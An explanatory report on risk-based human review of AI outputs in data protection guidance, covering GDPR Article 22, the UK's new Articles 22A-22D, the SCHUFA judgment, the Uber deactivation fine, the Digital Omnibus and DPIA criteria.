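# Matching human review of AI outputs to their effect on individuals: risk-based approaches in data protection guidance

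## Why human review is matched to the effect on people

Human review of an AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, before or after it takes effect. Data protection authorities, the public bodies that supervise how organisations use personal data, generally advise giving an output more human review the more it can affect someone.

Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) compares the risks of several AI uses in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for organisations that buy and use AI systems. The PCPD considers internal translation, such as translating a staff memo, less likely to have a significant impact on individuals than a chatbot that replies directly to customers. It also considers credit assessment riskier than personalised advertising, because people may be denied credit, such as a loan, as a result. The PCPD does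 not compare chatbots with credit assessment, but its short list of uses that may carry higher risk includes assessing creditworthiness and omits customer chatbots.

Suppose a company divides one reviewer's 40-hour week equally among 600 translations, 300 chatbot replies and 100 loan refusals. Each output gets 2.4 minutes, so the reviewer spends 24 hours on translations, where a colleague would probably notice a clumsy sentence anyway, and only four hours on loan refusals. Nobody can read a loan application properly in 2.4 minutes, let alone find a mistake in the data behind the score. Giving every output 20 minutes would solve this but would require more than eight full-time reviewers. If the reviewer instead spends 20 minutes on each refusal and none on the translations, 400 minutes remain for checking a sample of the chatbot's replies.

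The PCPD notes that risk depends on how an organisation uses a system and for what purpose, so the type of tool alone does not determine it. The same translation tool could garble an employee's written defence in a disciplinary case, and a chatbot's wrong answer about a deadline could harm a customer far more than one about opening hours.

### Personal data, profiling and outputs

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes an applicant's name and income, as well as the credit score a lender gives the applicant.

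Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The UK regulator's *What is ADM?* (ICO, 2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of an insurer whose system analyses drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", and turns the result into a risk score. Producing the score is profiling. If the insurer then bases the premium on the score without meaningful human involvement, it has also made an automated decision.

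In the loan case, likewise, the score is a profile and the refusal is a decision. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a score can itself be the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). "AI output" is a wider term that covers the scores, predictions, recommendations, texts and decisions a system produces about or for a person, so the translated memo and the chatbot's reply are outputs even without profiling.

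The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required each member state to set up an independent supervisory body, according to EU Monitor's summary, *Directive 1995/46*. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator is the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026. The regulator's role and powers did not change, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Documents from before that date carry the ICO's name.

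### Law, guidance and drafts

Much of the advice on human review is non-binding guidance, in which a regulator explains the law and usually recommends good practice. The GDPR, by contrast, binds organisations, and a breach can be expensive. Rijo connects an €825 million fine on Uber with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In Hong Kong, the PCPD says its recommendations are for general reference only and do not affect its powers under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. The recommended levels of human control are not binding, unlike the ordinance, and following them would presumably not excuse a breach of it.

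A single document can contain both law and advice. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers the law, the regulator's interpretation of it and its recommendations. The chapter on safeguards, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), contains examples of each. The UK GDPR legally requires an organisation to let people obtain human intervention in a significant automated decision. The ICO interprets this to mean that spot checks do not fulfil the duty. It also recommends keeping a record of how the human reviewed the decision.

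These UK texts are also drafts. The consultation on them ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft shows how the regulator is inclined to read the law, but the final wording may differ. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice informed by the finished guidance.

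### Oversight of a system and review of a case

Organisations can supervise a system without looking closely at any one person's case. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. People can exercise this oversight during design, during operation and in later audits. The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect.

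Human review is narrower and means one person examining one output or decision. At a lender, for example, a manager who checks every month whether refusals have jumped in a particular district is overseeing the scoring model, and may find a fault that no single file would reveal. A loan officer who compares the income recorded in one applicant's file with the payslips is reviewing a case, and may find that the model's output is wrong for this applicant even though its average accuracy is respectable. The ICO similarly notes that, in profiling, what is representative of a large part of the population is not guaranteed to hold for an individual.

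The ICO also distinguishes reviews by when they happen. Human involvement takes place while an organisation is making a decision, whereas a person can request human intervention after a solely automated significant decision. The loan officer's review counts as human involvement if the officer considers the file and can still change the result before the lender sends the refusal. If the refusal goes out automatically and the applicant then asks for someone to look at it, that review is human intervention.

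Review beforehand can protect people who would never complain, while review on request helps only those who learn of the decision, understand enough of it to object and take the trouble to do so. For this reason the ICO's draft discusses explanation at length. A refused applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation must act on a request within one month, but can extend this by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several. That may be too slow for someone who needed the money to complete a house purchase. Review on request is cheaper, though, and the organisation can learn from the results. The ICO suggests that if reviewers often change decisions, the system may not be performing properly.

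The EDPS warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

### A threshold or a graduated scale

There are two main ways to match human control to the effect on people. One is to set a threshold, so that special duties apply only when a decision meets certain conditions. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out three conditions for the UK: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement. When all three are met, the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and allow them to contest the outcome. The rest of data protection law applies whether or not these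 conditions are met.

The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A translated memo would not normally have a significant effect, since it involves no decision about anyone. Most chatbot replies wouldn't either, unless the chatbot did something like refuse a benefit claim.

The other design is a graduated scale, on which human control rises with risk. The PCPD recommends full automation where risk is minimal or low, human control of the decision where risk is high, and supervision and intervention in between. It treats a system as high-risk if it is likely to have a significant impact on individuals. Under the scale, staff can monitor the chatbot, to which the threshold mostly does not apply, and step in when necessary without approving every reply. The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, but it is a law about AI systems,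 not a guide to data protection.

In the threshold design, human involvement helps determine whether the special duties apply at all. The ICO describes an employer whose clocking-in system flags repeated lateness. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, so the decision is not solely automated and the duties do not arise. This gives organisations a reason to include a reviewer for appearance's sake, which is why it matters so much whether the involvement is meaningful. The Hong Kong scale offers no such exemption. It recommends having a person in control of the decision as the safeguard for high-risk systems.

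An advantage of the threshold is that, where it is law, a refused applicant can insist on a review. Someone refused a loan in Hong Kong cannot enforce the PCPD's scale, and the organisation judges the risk itself. A lender could sensibly use both, allocating its reviewers' time according to a scale and meeting the legal duties wherever the threshold applies.

### From the 1995 directive to the Asian frameworks

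The threshold is the much older design. Rijo explains that France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counted fewer than a handful of countries with comparable provisions before the EU took up the idea.

Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) told member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects on them or significantly affects them, if it is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, performance at work, reliability or conduct. Bygrave reports that the European Commission apparently considered sending a commercial brochure to people on a computer-selected list too trivial to affect them significantly.

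The Commission's reasons, which Bygrave quotes, remain relevant. It wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and it feared that institutions would judge them solely by their "data shadow". It also worried that human decision-makers might give a computer's result too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". This can happen even when a person signs the decision, so Bygrave argued that a decision formally attributed to a person could still count as solely automated if nobody had actively assessed the computer's result.

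The GDPR repealed the directive and carried the rule forward as Article 22, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 added explicit references to profiling and made human intervention a minimum safeguard where an organisation relies on a contract or explicit consent to make such decisions. Article 15 of the directive had mentioned only arrangements that allow a person to put their point of view.

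Graduated scales appeared in Asian guidance shortly afterwards. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition in 2020. Hong Kong's PCPD issued ethical guidance in August 2021, mainly for organisations that develop and use AI, with human oversight as one of its seven principles. The PCPD issued the 2024 guide because more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, were buying AI systems instead of building their own.

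European rules on automated decisions are still changing. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, UK law now permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits for special category data such as health or ethnicity. In October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on a wider reform of digital law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. Their position is a negotiating mandate and does not itself change Article 22.

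## When an automated decision is significant under EU and UK law

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed since the EU adopted it in 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The rule has the same three conditions as the UK's: a decision, no meaningful human involvement and a serious enough effect. The GDPR does not define these terms, so most of the detail comes from regulators' guidance and court judgments.

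Data protection authorities have long read Article 22 as a prohibition, although its wording suggests a right that people must claim for themselves. The EU's Court of Justice also read it as a prohibition in December 2023. Under this reading, a lender needs an exception before it automates any refusals, and can't automate them all and wait to see who complains.

The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. An organisation may base these decisions on special category data only with explicit consent or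 under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. Under the European regulators' 2018 guidelines, the organisation should consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Their example is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first filtering out irrelevant applications automatically. An employer with 40 applications would struggle to make the same argument.

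Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties on their own. The 2018 guidelines do not treat the sentence about children as an absolute ban.

### What counts as a significant effect

Those guidelines, usually cited as WP251, remain the main European guidance on significance. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, wrote them, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them in May 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but those authorities also enforce the GDPR.

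A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, legal status or position under a contract. Such effects are usually easy to recognise. WP251's examples include cancelling a contract, refusing housing benefit and denying someone entry to a country.

Similarly significant effects are harder to identify. WP251 requires an effect great or important enough "to be worthy of attention", which is a vague standard. It adds that the decision must have the potential to do at least one of three things: significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices; have a prolonged or permanent impact; or, at the extreme, exclude people or discriminate against them. A three-day block on a courier's account may have no lasting impact, but it could still meet the first criterion by costing the courier half a week's pay.

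The working party conceded that it was difficult to be precise about which decisions are significant. It said decisions could qualify if they affect eligibility for credit, access to health services, employment opportunities or access to education, such as university admission.

The test concerns potential effects, so an organisation has to apply it before knowing how a decision will turn out for anyone. The organisation must also consider whom the decision could affect because, according to WP251, processing that has little impact on most people may significantly affect minority groups or vulnerable adults.

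An automated decision can be significant even when little money is at stake. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. It is difficult to look for work or deal with a bank without a phone contract. The case proceeded on the basis that Article 22 was relevant, and the Court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

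### Credit, recruitment, advertising and recommendations

The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the clearest case, and recital 71 gives it as an example. Changes to existing credit are less clear. WP251 gives the example of a card company that cuts a customer's limit based on an analysis of other customers who live in the same area and use the same shops, rather than on the customer's own repayment record. The ICO describes a bank whose system decides, from spending and repayment history, whether to offer someone a higher limit, and classifies this as solely automated. Whether losing such an offer is significant presumably depends on how badly the customer needs the credit.

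Recital 71 also gives recruitment as an example, and WP251 covers decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage. It is usually difficult to recognise that the system has made a decision at all. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions with significant effects. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, employers did not realise they were doing so.

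Suppose a system ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications carefully before choosing whom to interview. A human decides about those 40, but the ranking in effect rejects the other 460, whose applications nobody reads, even though the recruiter would probably say that a human makes every hiring decision. In its draft, the ICO supports this reading by expecting human involvement in each decision about a person and not accepting occasional spot checks.

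Most targeted advertising does not affect people enough to count as a significant decision. WP251 gives the example of an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop, shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in clothes. Advertising can be significant, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, how the advertisement reaches them and whether the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. For example, a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may take one and fall further into debt. Personalised prices could also qualify if they are so high that they effectively bar someone from a product or service.

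The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special category data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that the ban holds even where the platform has a valid legal basis for the processing under the GDPR. Because the ban applies whatever an advertisement's effect, nobody has to establish whether the advertisement significantly affected a particular person, which would be nearly impossible in most cases.

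The same guidelines, which the EDPB adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, also address recommender systems, which choose and order what users see. The EDPB says "it cannot be excluded" that presenting specific content through such a system is a decision under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences for individuals. This cautious wording leaves most recommendations outside the rule. Similarly, under the UK draft, a video service's suggestions are solely automated decisions that typically lack a significant effect, but an online game that profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing is likely to have one. The draft also mentions recommendations that nudge susceptible teenagers towards unhealthy eating.

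If a feed did count as a significant decision, the platform would need one of the Article 22 exceptions, probably explicit consent, and would have to offer human intervention. It is hard to picture how that would work for a feed that changes every time the user opens it. A reviewer could examine why a child kept seeing a certain type of video, but could not approve each one. The EDPB advises platforms to present the available recommender options equally, not to steer users towards the one based on profiling, and to stop collecting and processing data to profile them while the non-profiling option is active. For most users, these measures are probably more useful than a right to have someone review the feed.

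### When a score is already the decision

The *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 concerned a system that produces a score but not the final outcome. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders and other businesses. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held and asked it to delete entries they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

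The data protection authority in Hesse declined to take action against SCHUFA. The applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a probability value. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling. To assess the effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the lender refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. It concluded that producing the score is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

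The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not then use the right of access to make the agency explain the logic of an automated decision, because the agency would not have taken one. The lender would have to provide the explanation but would generally not know how the agency had calculated the score.

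Putting a person at the end of the process does not necessarily take it outside Article 22. Suppose three lenders buy the same score. The first automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off. At the second, an officer opens each low-scoring file but approves only two in a hundred. At the third, officers compare the score with payslips, rent and recent changes in the applicant's life, and approve 30 in a hundred. The first lender draws strongly on the score, and the second very probably does too. The third has a good argument that the score is one piece of evidence among several. The Court did not set a percentage, so these figures only illustrate the direction of its reasoning.

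Human review therefore has to take place after the score is produced and before the outcome is decided, and it must have a real chance of leading to a different outcome from the one the score suggests. The agency could in theory review scores before sending them out, but its staff would know little about the applicant beyond the data that went into the model. The lender is usually better placed to do the review because it has the applicant's payslips and can telephone the applicant.

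Whether the agency's score is a decision depends on how its customers use it, which the agency may not know. If they draw strongly on the score, the agency itself needs an exception, and it normally has no contract with the applicant to rely on. It could set conditions on how customers use scores, or ask them how often they depart from them. By the same reasoning, a company that sells rankings of job candidates or prospective tenants might be taking decisions about people it has never dealt with.

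### Uber's automatic deactivations

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Article 22 in claims by drivers against Uber and its competitor Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud, an effect that is hard to dismiss as insignificant. Uber said that employees in its risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted in 2021 that the decisions were not solely automated. The appeal court disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and it was not satisfied that their part in the decisions was more than symbolic.

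The court also found that Article 22 covered some of the automated systems that allocated rides or set pay, and ordered the companies to explain them. The rule therefore applies to much more than dismissals. One ride offer is trivial, but the offers a driver receives over a month determine their income.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reached a related conclusion in August 2026 and fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its main EU establishment in Amsterdam. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over information for drivers and €290 million in 2024 over data transfers outside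 the EU.

The new case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings and automatically deactivated accounts flagged for suspected fraud or too low a rating, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The AP found that suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation.

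Following the structure of Article 22, the AP found no human intervention in these decisions and considered their effect significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot carry passengers or earn money. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

Uber rejects the decision and has said it will appeal. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. It said it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that low ratings had led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure covers only low ratings in a single year, so it excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which helps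 to explain its size.

The appeal may settle the factual question of whether software alone ever closed accounts permanently. If the AP's view of the temporary suspensions prevails, an organisation cannot assume that a decision is insignificant just because someone can reverse it a few days later. A driver who loses access to their account in the meantime may be unable to pay rent on time. The ICO's draft similarly says that an automatic freeze on a bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision.

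### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the significance threshold but changed the rules for decisions that meet it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the new Articles 22A to 22D, which have no retroactive effect. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government as calling the result a "more permissive framework".

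Article 22A defines when a decision is solely automated and when it is significant. Article 22B sets the restrictions, Article 22C sets the safeguards, and Article 22D lets the government add detail through regulations.

An organisation may now take significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented or that a law authorises it. It still cannot rely on the "recognised legitimate interest" ground, which covers public-interest purposes that the law has approved in advance. That ground does not require an organisation to weigh its purpose against the person's interests, so it would be a weak basis for an automated refusal.

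The rule is much stricter if a decision is based even partly on special category data. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest condition together with contractual necessity or a legal requirement or authorisation. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* contrasts this with the relaxed regime for other data. A lender whose model uses 200 variables could fall under the stricter rule because of just one, such as regular payments to a clinic from which the model infers an illness.

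Article 22C sets out the UK's four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. A refused loan applicant can therefore ask for a person to review the case in both the UK and the EU. UK and EU law differ more for a company in SCHUFA's position. It has no contract with the applicant, but in the UK it could probably rely on legitimate interests, as long as it used no special category data and provided the safeguards.

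The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 on the new terms defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. This is broad enough to include a score, but the system must evaluate personal information and not merely apply a simple rule that a person has already set. A payment machine does not make a decision when it rejects a type of card that the shop has chosen not to accept. A lettings platform's system does make one if it analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease.

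This distinction could be hard to apply. WP251 treats a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision, even without profiling. Under the ICO's draft, one could argue that a person made the decision earlier by setting the speed limit and the penalty. Yet the draft also lists fines among its examples of legal effects. An organisation with a fixed income cut-off for loans might make the same argument. The finished guidance would be more useful if it settled the point.

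Under the draft, a decision's significance depends on how far it affects someone's finances, employment, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour or choices. The last three go beyond WP251's list of typical cases. An automated rating that damages a person's professional standing could be significant even if no one has yet refused that person anything. In another example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their rate of pay for each shift. The ICO considers this a solely automated decision that can have significant effects, even though the worker keeps the job.

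The draft also advises that when a decision is serious for some people and trivial for others, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can separate the two groups accurately. Suppose an online shop automatically withdraws the option to pay later from 10,000 customers. Most will use a debit card instead, but a few were relying on the option to replace a broken cooker. The shop probably cannot tell who they are, so it would offer the safeguards to all 10,000.

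The ICO has not finalised its draft guidance and plans to keep the previous version available until it does. Vaswani and Leiu (2026) report in *Automated decision making* that the regulations requiring the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice took effect on 12 May 2026. Articles 22A to 22D are already binding and do not depend on the draft.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission also wanted to make it easier for organisations to take automated decisions. It included a new version of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. The new version would have replaced the right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement that organisations may take them under the same conditions as before, which are contract, legal authorisation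 and explicit consent.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also saw a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Changing "prohibited unless" to "permitted if" could matter even if the list of conditions stays the same, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously.

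The proposal would also have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. This could have mattered more in practice than the new opening words. The employer with 40 applications can hardly claim today that automatic sifting is necessary, but would have had a much better argument under the proposal.

Member states did not accept the new structure. By March 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), their first compromise draft had dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, confirmed that the next draft preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. But that draft kept the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, which would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without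 automation.

In June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still included the recital. It again referred to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and added that if several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. The drafts therefore kept the form of the prohibition but made one of its exceptions easier to use. It is uncertain how much easier, because a recital guides interpretation of the article but cannot override it.

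The member states' ambassadors were due to approve the Presidency's June text, but the item came off their agenda and passed to the incoming Irish Presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October. White notes that negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament also has a position. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's work was on hold in December 2026 because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party.

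### Outputs that influence a decision without making it

An automated output can influence a decision to varying degrees, but Article 22 and its UK successors either apply or do not. Suppose a caseworker sees a fraud score of 82 out of 100 next to a benefit claim, spends ten minutes on the file and refuses the claim. The caseworker considered the evidence and could have approved the claim, so the decision is not solely automated and the claimant has no right under Article 22 to human intervention. Yet the score may have influenced how the caseworker read every document. A gap in the claimant's bank statements that would otherwise have looked like an oversight may have looked like concealment.

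*SCHUFA* would bring the score within Article 22 if the caseworkers drew strongly on the score and the Court extended its reasoning from contracts to benefits. A score that changes the result in one case out of ten would probably remain outside it, even though the people in those cases lose just as much as anyone refused by a fully automated system.

The usual reply is that the rest of the GDPR still protects them. The benefits office must have a legal basis for the score, use accurate data, treat people fairly and tell them how it uses their information. The claimant can ask for a copy of the data and have mistakes corrected. People can object to profiling based on legitimate interests or a public task, and they can stop profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason. The duty to assess high-risk uses in advance also covers automated evaluations that feed into a human decision.

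This is a good answer to the claim that such outputs are unprotected, but it is less convincing on human review. If the score is high because the office recorded the claimant's income incorrectly, correcting the figure may solve the problem, but there is nothing to correct if the model has drawn an unfair conclusion from accurate data. An objection can force the office to justify the profiling, but it does not guarantee that someone will reconsider the refusal. The claimant may have a right of appeal under benefits law, but a job applicant often has no comparable right.

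If the threshold were lowered so that every influential output carried a right to human intervention, organisations would have to review film recommendations as well as loan refusals, and reviewers would have less time for each. A lender or benefits office can instead offer a second review when a score has played a substantial part in an adverse decision, even where Article 22 does not require one. The second reviewer could then look at evidence such as bank statements before seeing the score.

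## How organisations assess the risk an AI output poses to a person

An organisation has to plan its human review before it knows which outputs will be wrong or whom they will hurt, so it needs to estimate the harm its system could do. EU law often requires it to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which documents the risks that a use of personal data poses to people and the measures against them. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, recommends a similar assessment when an organisation buys an AI system or significantly updates one.

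### When the GDPR requires a DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three uses always require a DPIA. The first is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, when the organisation uses the results to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The others are large-scale use of special category data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places.

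This rule omits the word "solely", which appears in Article 22, so a lender that systematically scores its applicants needs a DPIA even if its officers read every file.

For other uses the organisation must judge the risk itself. The Article 29 Working Party published guidelines on this in 2017, known as WP248, and the EDPB later endorsed them. They contain nine criteria, which Rijo lists in *DPIA* (2026):

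- scoring people or predicting something about them
- making automated decisions that have a legal effect on them or affect them to a similar degree
- monitoring them systematically
- using special category data or other very personal information
- using data on a large scale
- merging data from separate sources
- using data about vulnerable people, including children and employees
- applying new technology
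- keeping people from exercising a right or obtaining a service

A use that meets two criteria will in most cases need a DPIA, although one can be enough. Loan scoring meets at least three, since it evaluates people, leads to significant decisions and can keep someone from getting credit. A customer chatbot might meet two if it is new technology and handles conversations on a large scale. Even the tool that translates staff memos could meet two, because the guidelines count employees as vulnerable and the tool may be innovative. That tool probably needs less scrutiny than a credit model, and the words "in most cases" allow an organisation to decide against a DPIA. The number of criteria met helps an organisation decide whether to carry out a DPIA, but it is a poor measure of how high the risk is.

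A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains despite those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to 14 in complex cases. An organisation that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

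The GDPR does not prescribe a format for data protection impact assessments. The EDPB has drafted a common one, *Template 2026 for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), with an *Explainer* (2026). The consultation on the template closed on 9 June 2026 and the EDPB then began reviewing the responses, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes the template as voluntary for now but possibly mandatory later. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' organisations, asked the EDPB to let organisations match the level of detail to the severity and likelihood of the risks, because it was concerned that some fields could become very burdensome without improving the analysis.

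### Describing the use and the people affected

An assessment starts with a description of what the organisation will do with the data. For an AI system, this needs to cover how the output will be used. "Credit scoring" could mean that an officer sees a score beside the applicant's payslips, or that software refuses everyone who scores below 600. The PCPD considers a fully autonomous system potentially riskier than one that makes recommendations to a person, especially if the decisions significantly affect individuals.

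The organisation then lists the people the output could affect, who often outnumber the users. A loan refusal also affects the applicant's partner if they were going to buy a house together, and a mistranslated memo may harm an employee who is mentioned in it but never reads it. Under the EDPB's draft, the organisation should take account of people who are dependent or vulnerable, such as children, patients, workers and migrants, because their situation can make a risk more likely or more severe.

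The PCPD recommends that a team from several departments assess the risk, including staff responsible for privacy compliance. This seems sensible, since the data scientist may know the model's error rate while only the complaints staff know what happens to people after an error. Alessandro Mantelero considers data protection officers the most suitable people to carry out a related assessment of fundamental rights, given the right training, in an interview published by the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT, *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*). Under the GDPR, an organisation that has such an officer must seek their advice on a DPIA but remains responsible for it.

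### Listing the harms and judging their size

Some of the PCPD's factors concern the data: its lawful uses, volume, sensitivity, accuracy and security, and the likelihood and severity of a leak or misuse. Others concern the system's wider effects, both beneficial and harmful, on individuals, the organisation and the community. These factors include how probable, severe and long-lasting the effects are, and whether the protective measures are adequate.

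To judge whether an effect may be significant, the PCPD suggests starting with the types of harm that could result. It mentions financial and bodily harm, discrimination, psychological harm, lack of autonomy and loss of control over personal data. The effects may concern a person's legal or human rights, prospects in work or education, or access to services. The PCPD also lists uses that may carry higher risk:

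- identifying people in real time from biometric data, such as their faces
- evaluating eligibility for social welfare or public services
- assessing job applicants, evaluating performance or ending employment
- evaluating creditworthiness for automated financial decisions
- AI-assisted analysis of medical images, or AI-assisted therapies

The list is a starting point, and a use can be risky without appearing on it.

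The EDPB's draft separates harms that occur when something goes wrong from those that occur even when everything works as designed. A lender's software malfunctions if it mixes up two applicants with the same name, but it may be working as intended when it gives low scores to people who have recently moved to the country because they have no local credit history. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes could catch the mix-up but miss the harm from the low scores, so the assessment needs to cover both kinds of harm.

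Probability is hard to judge, partly because it depends on whether the assessor is considering one person or everyone affected. If a model wrongly refuses one applicant in 1,000, any particular applicant is unlikely to be wrongly refused, but a lender with 50,000 applications a year should expect about 50 wrong refusals. The EDPB's draft treats a very large number of people as a factor that can raise the risk.

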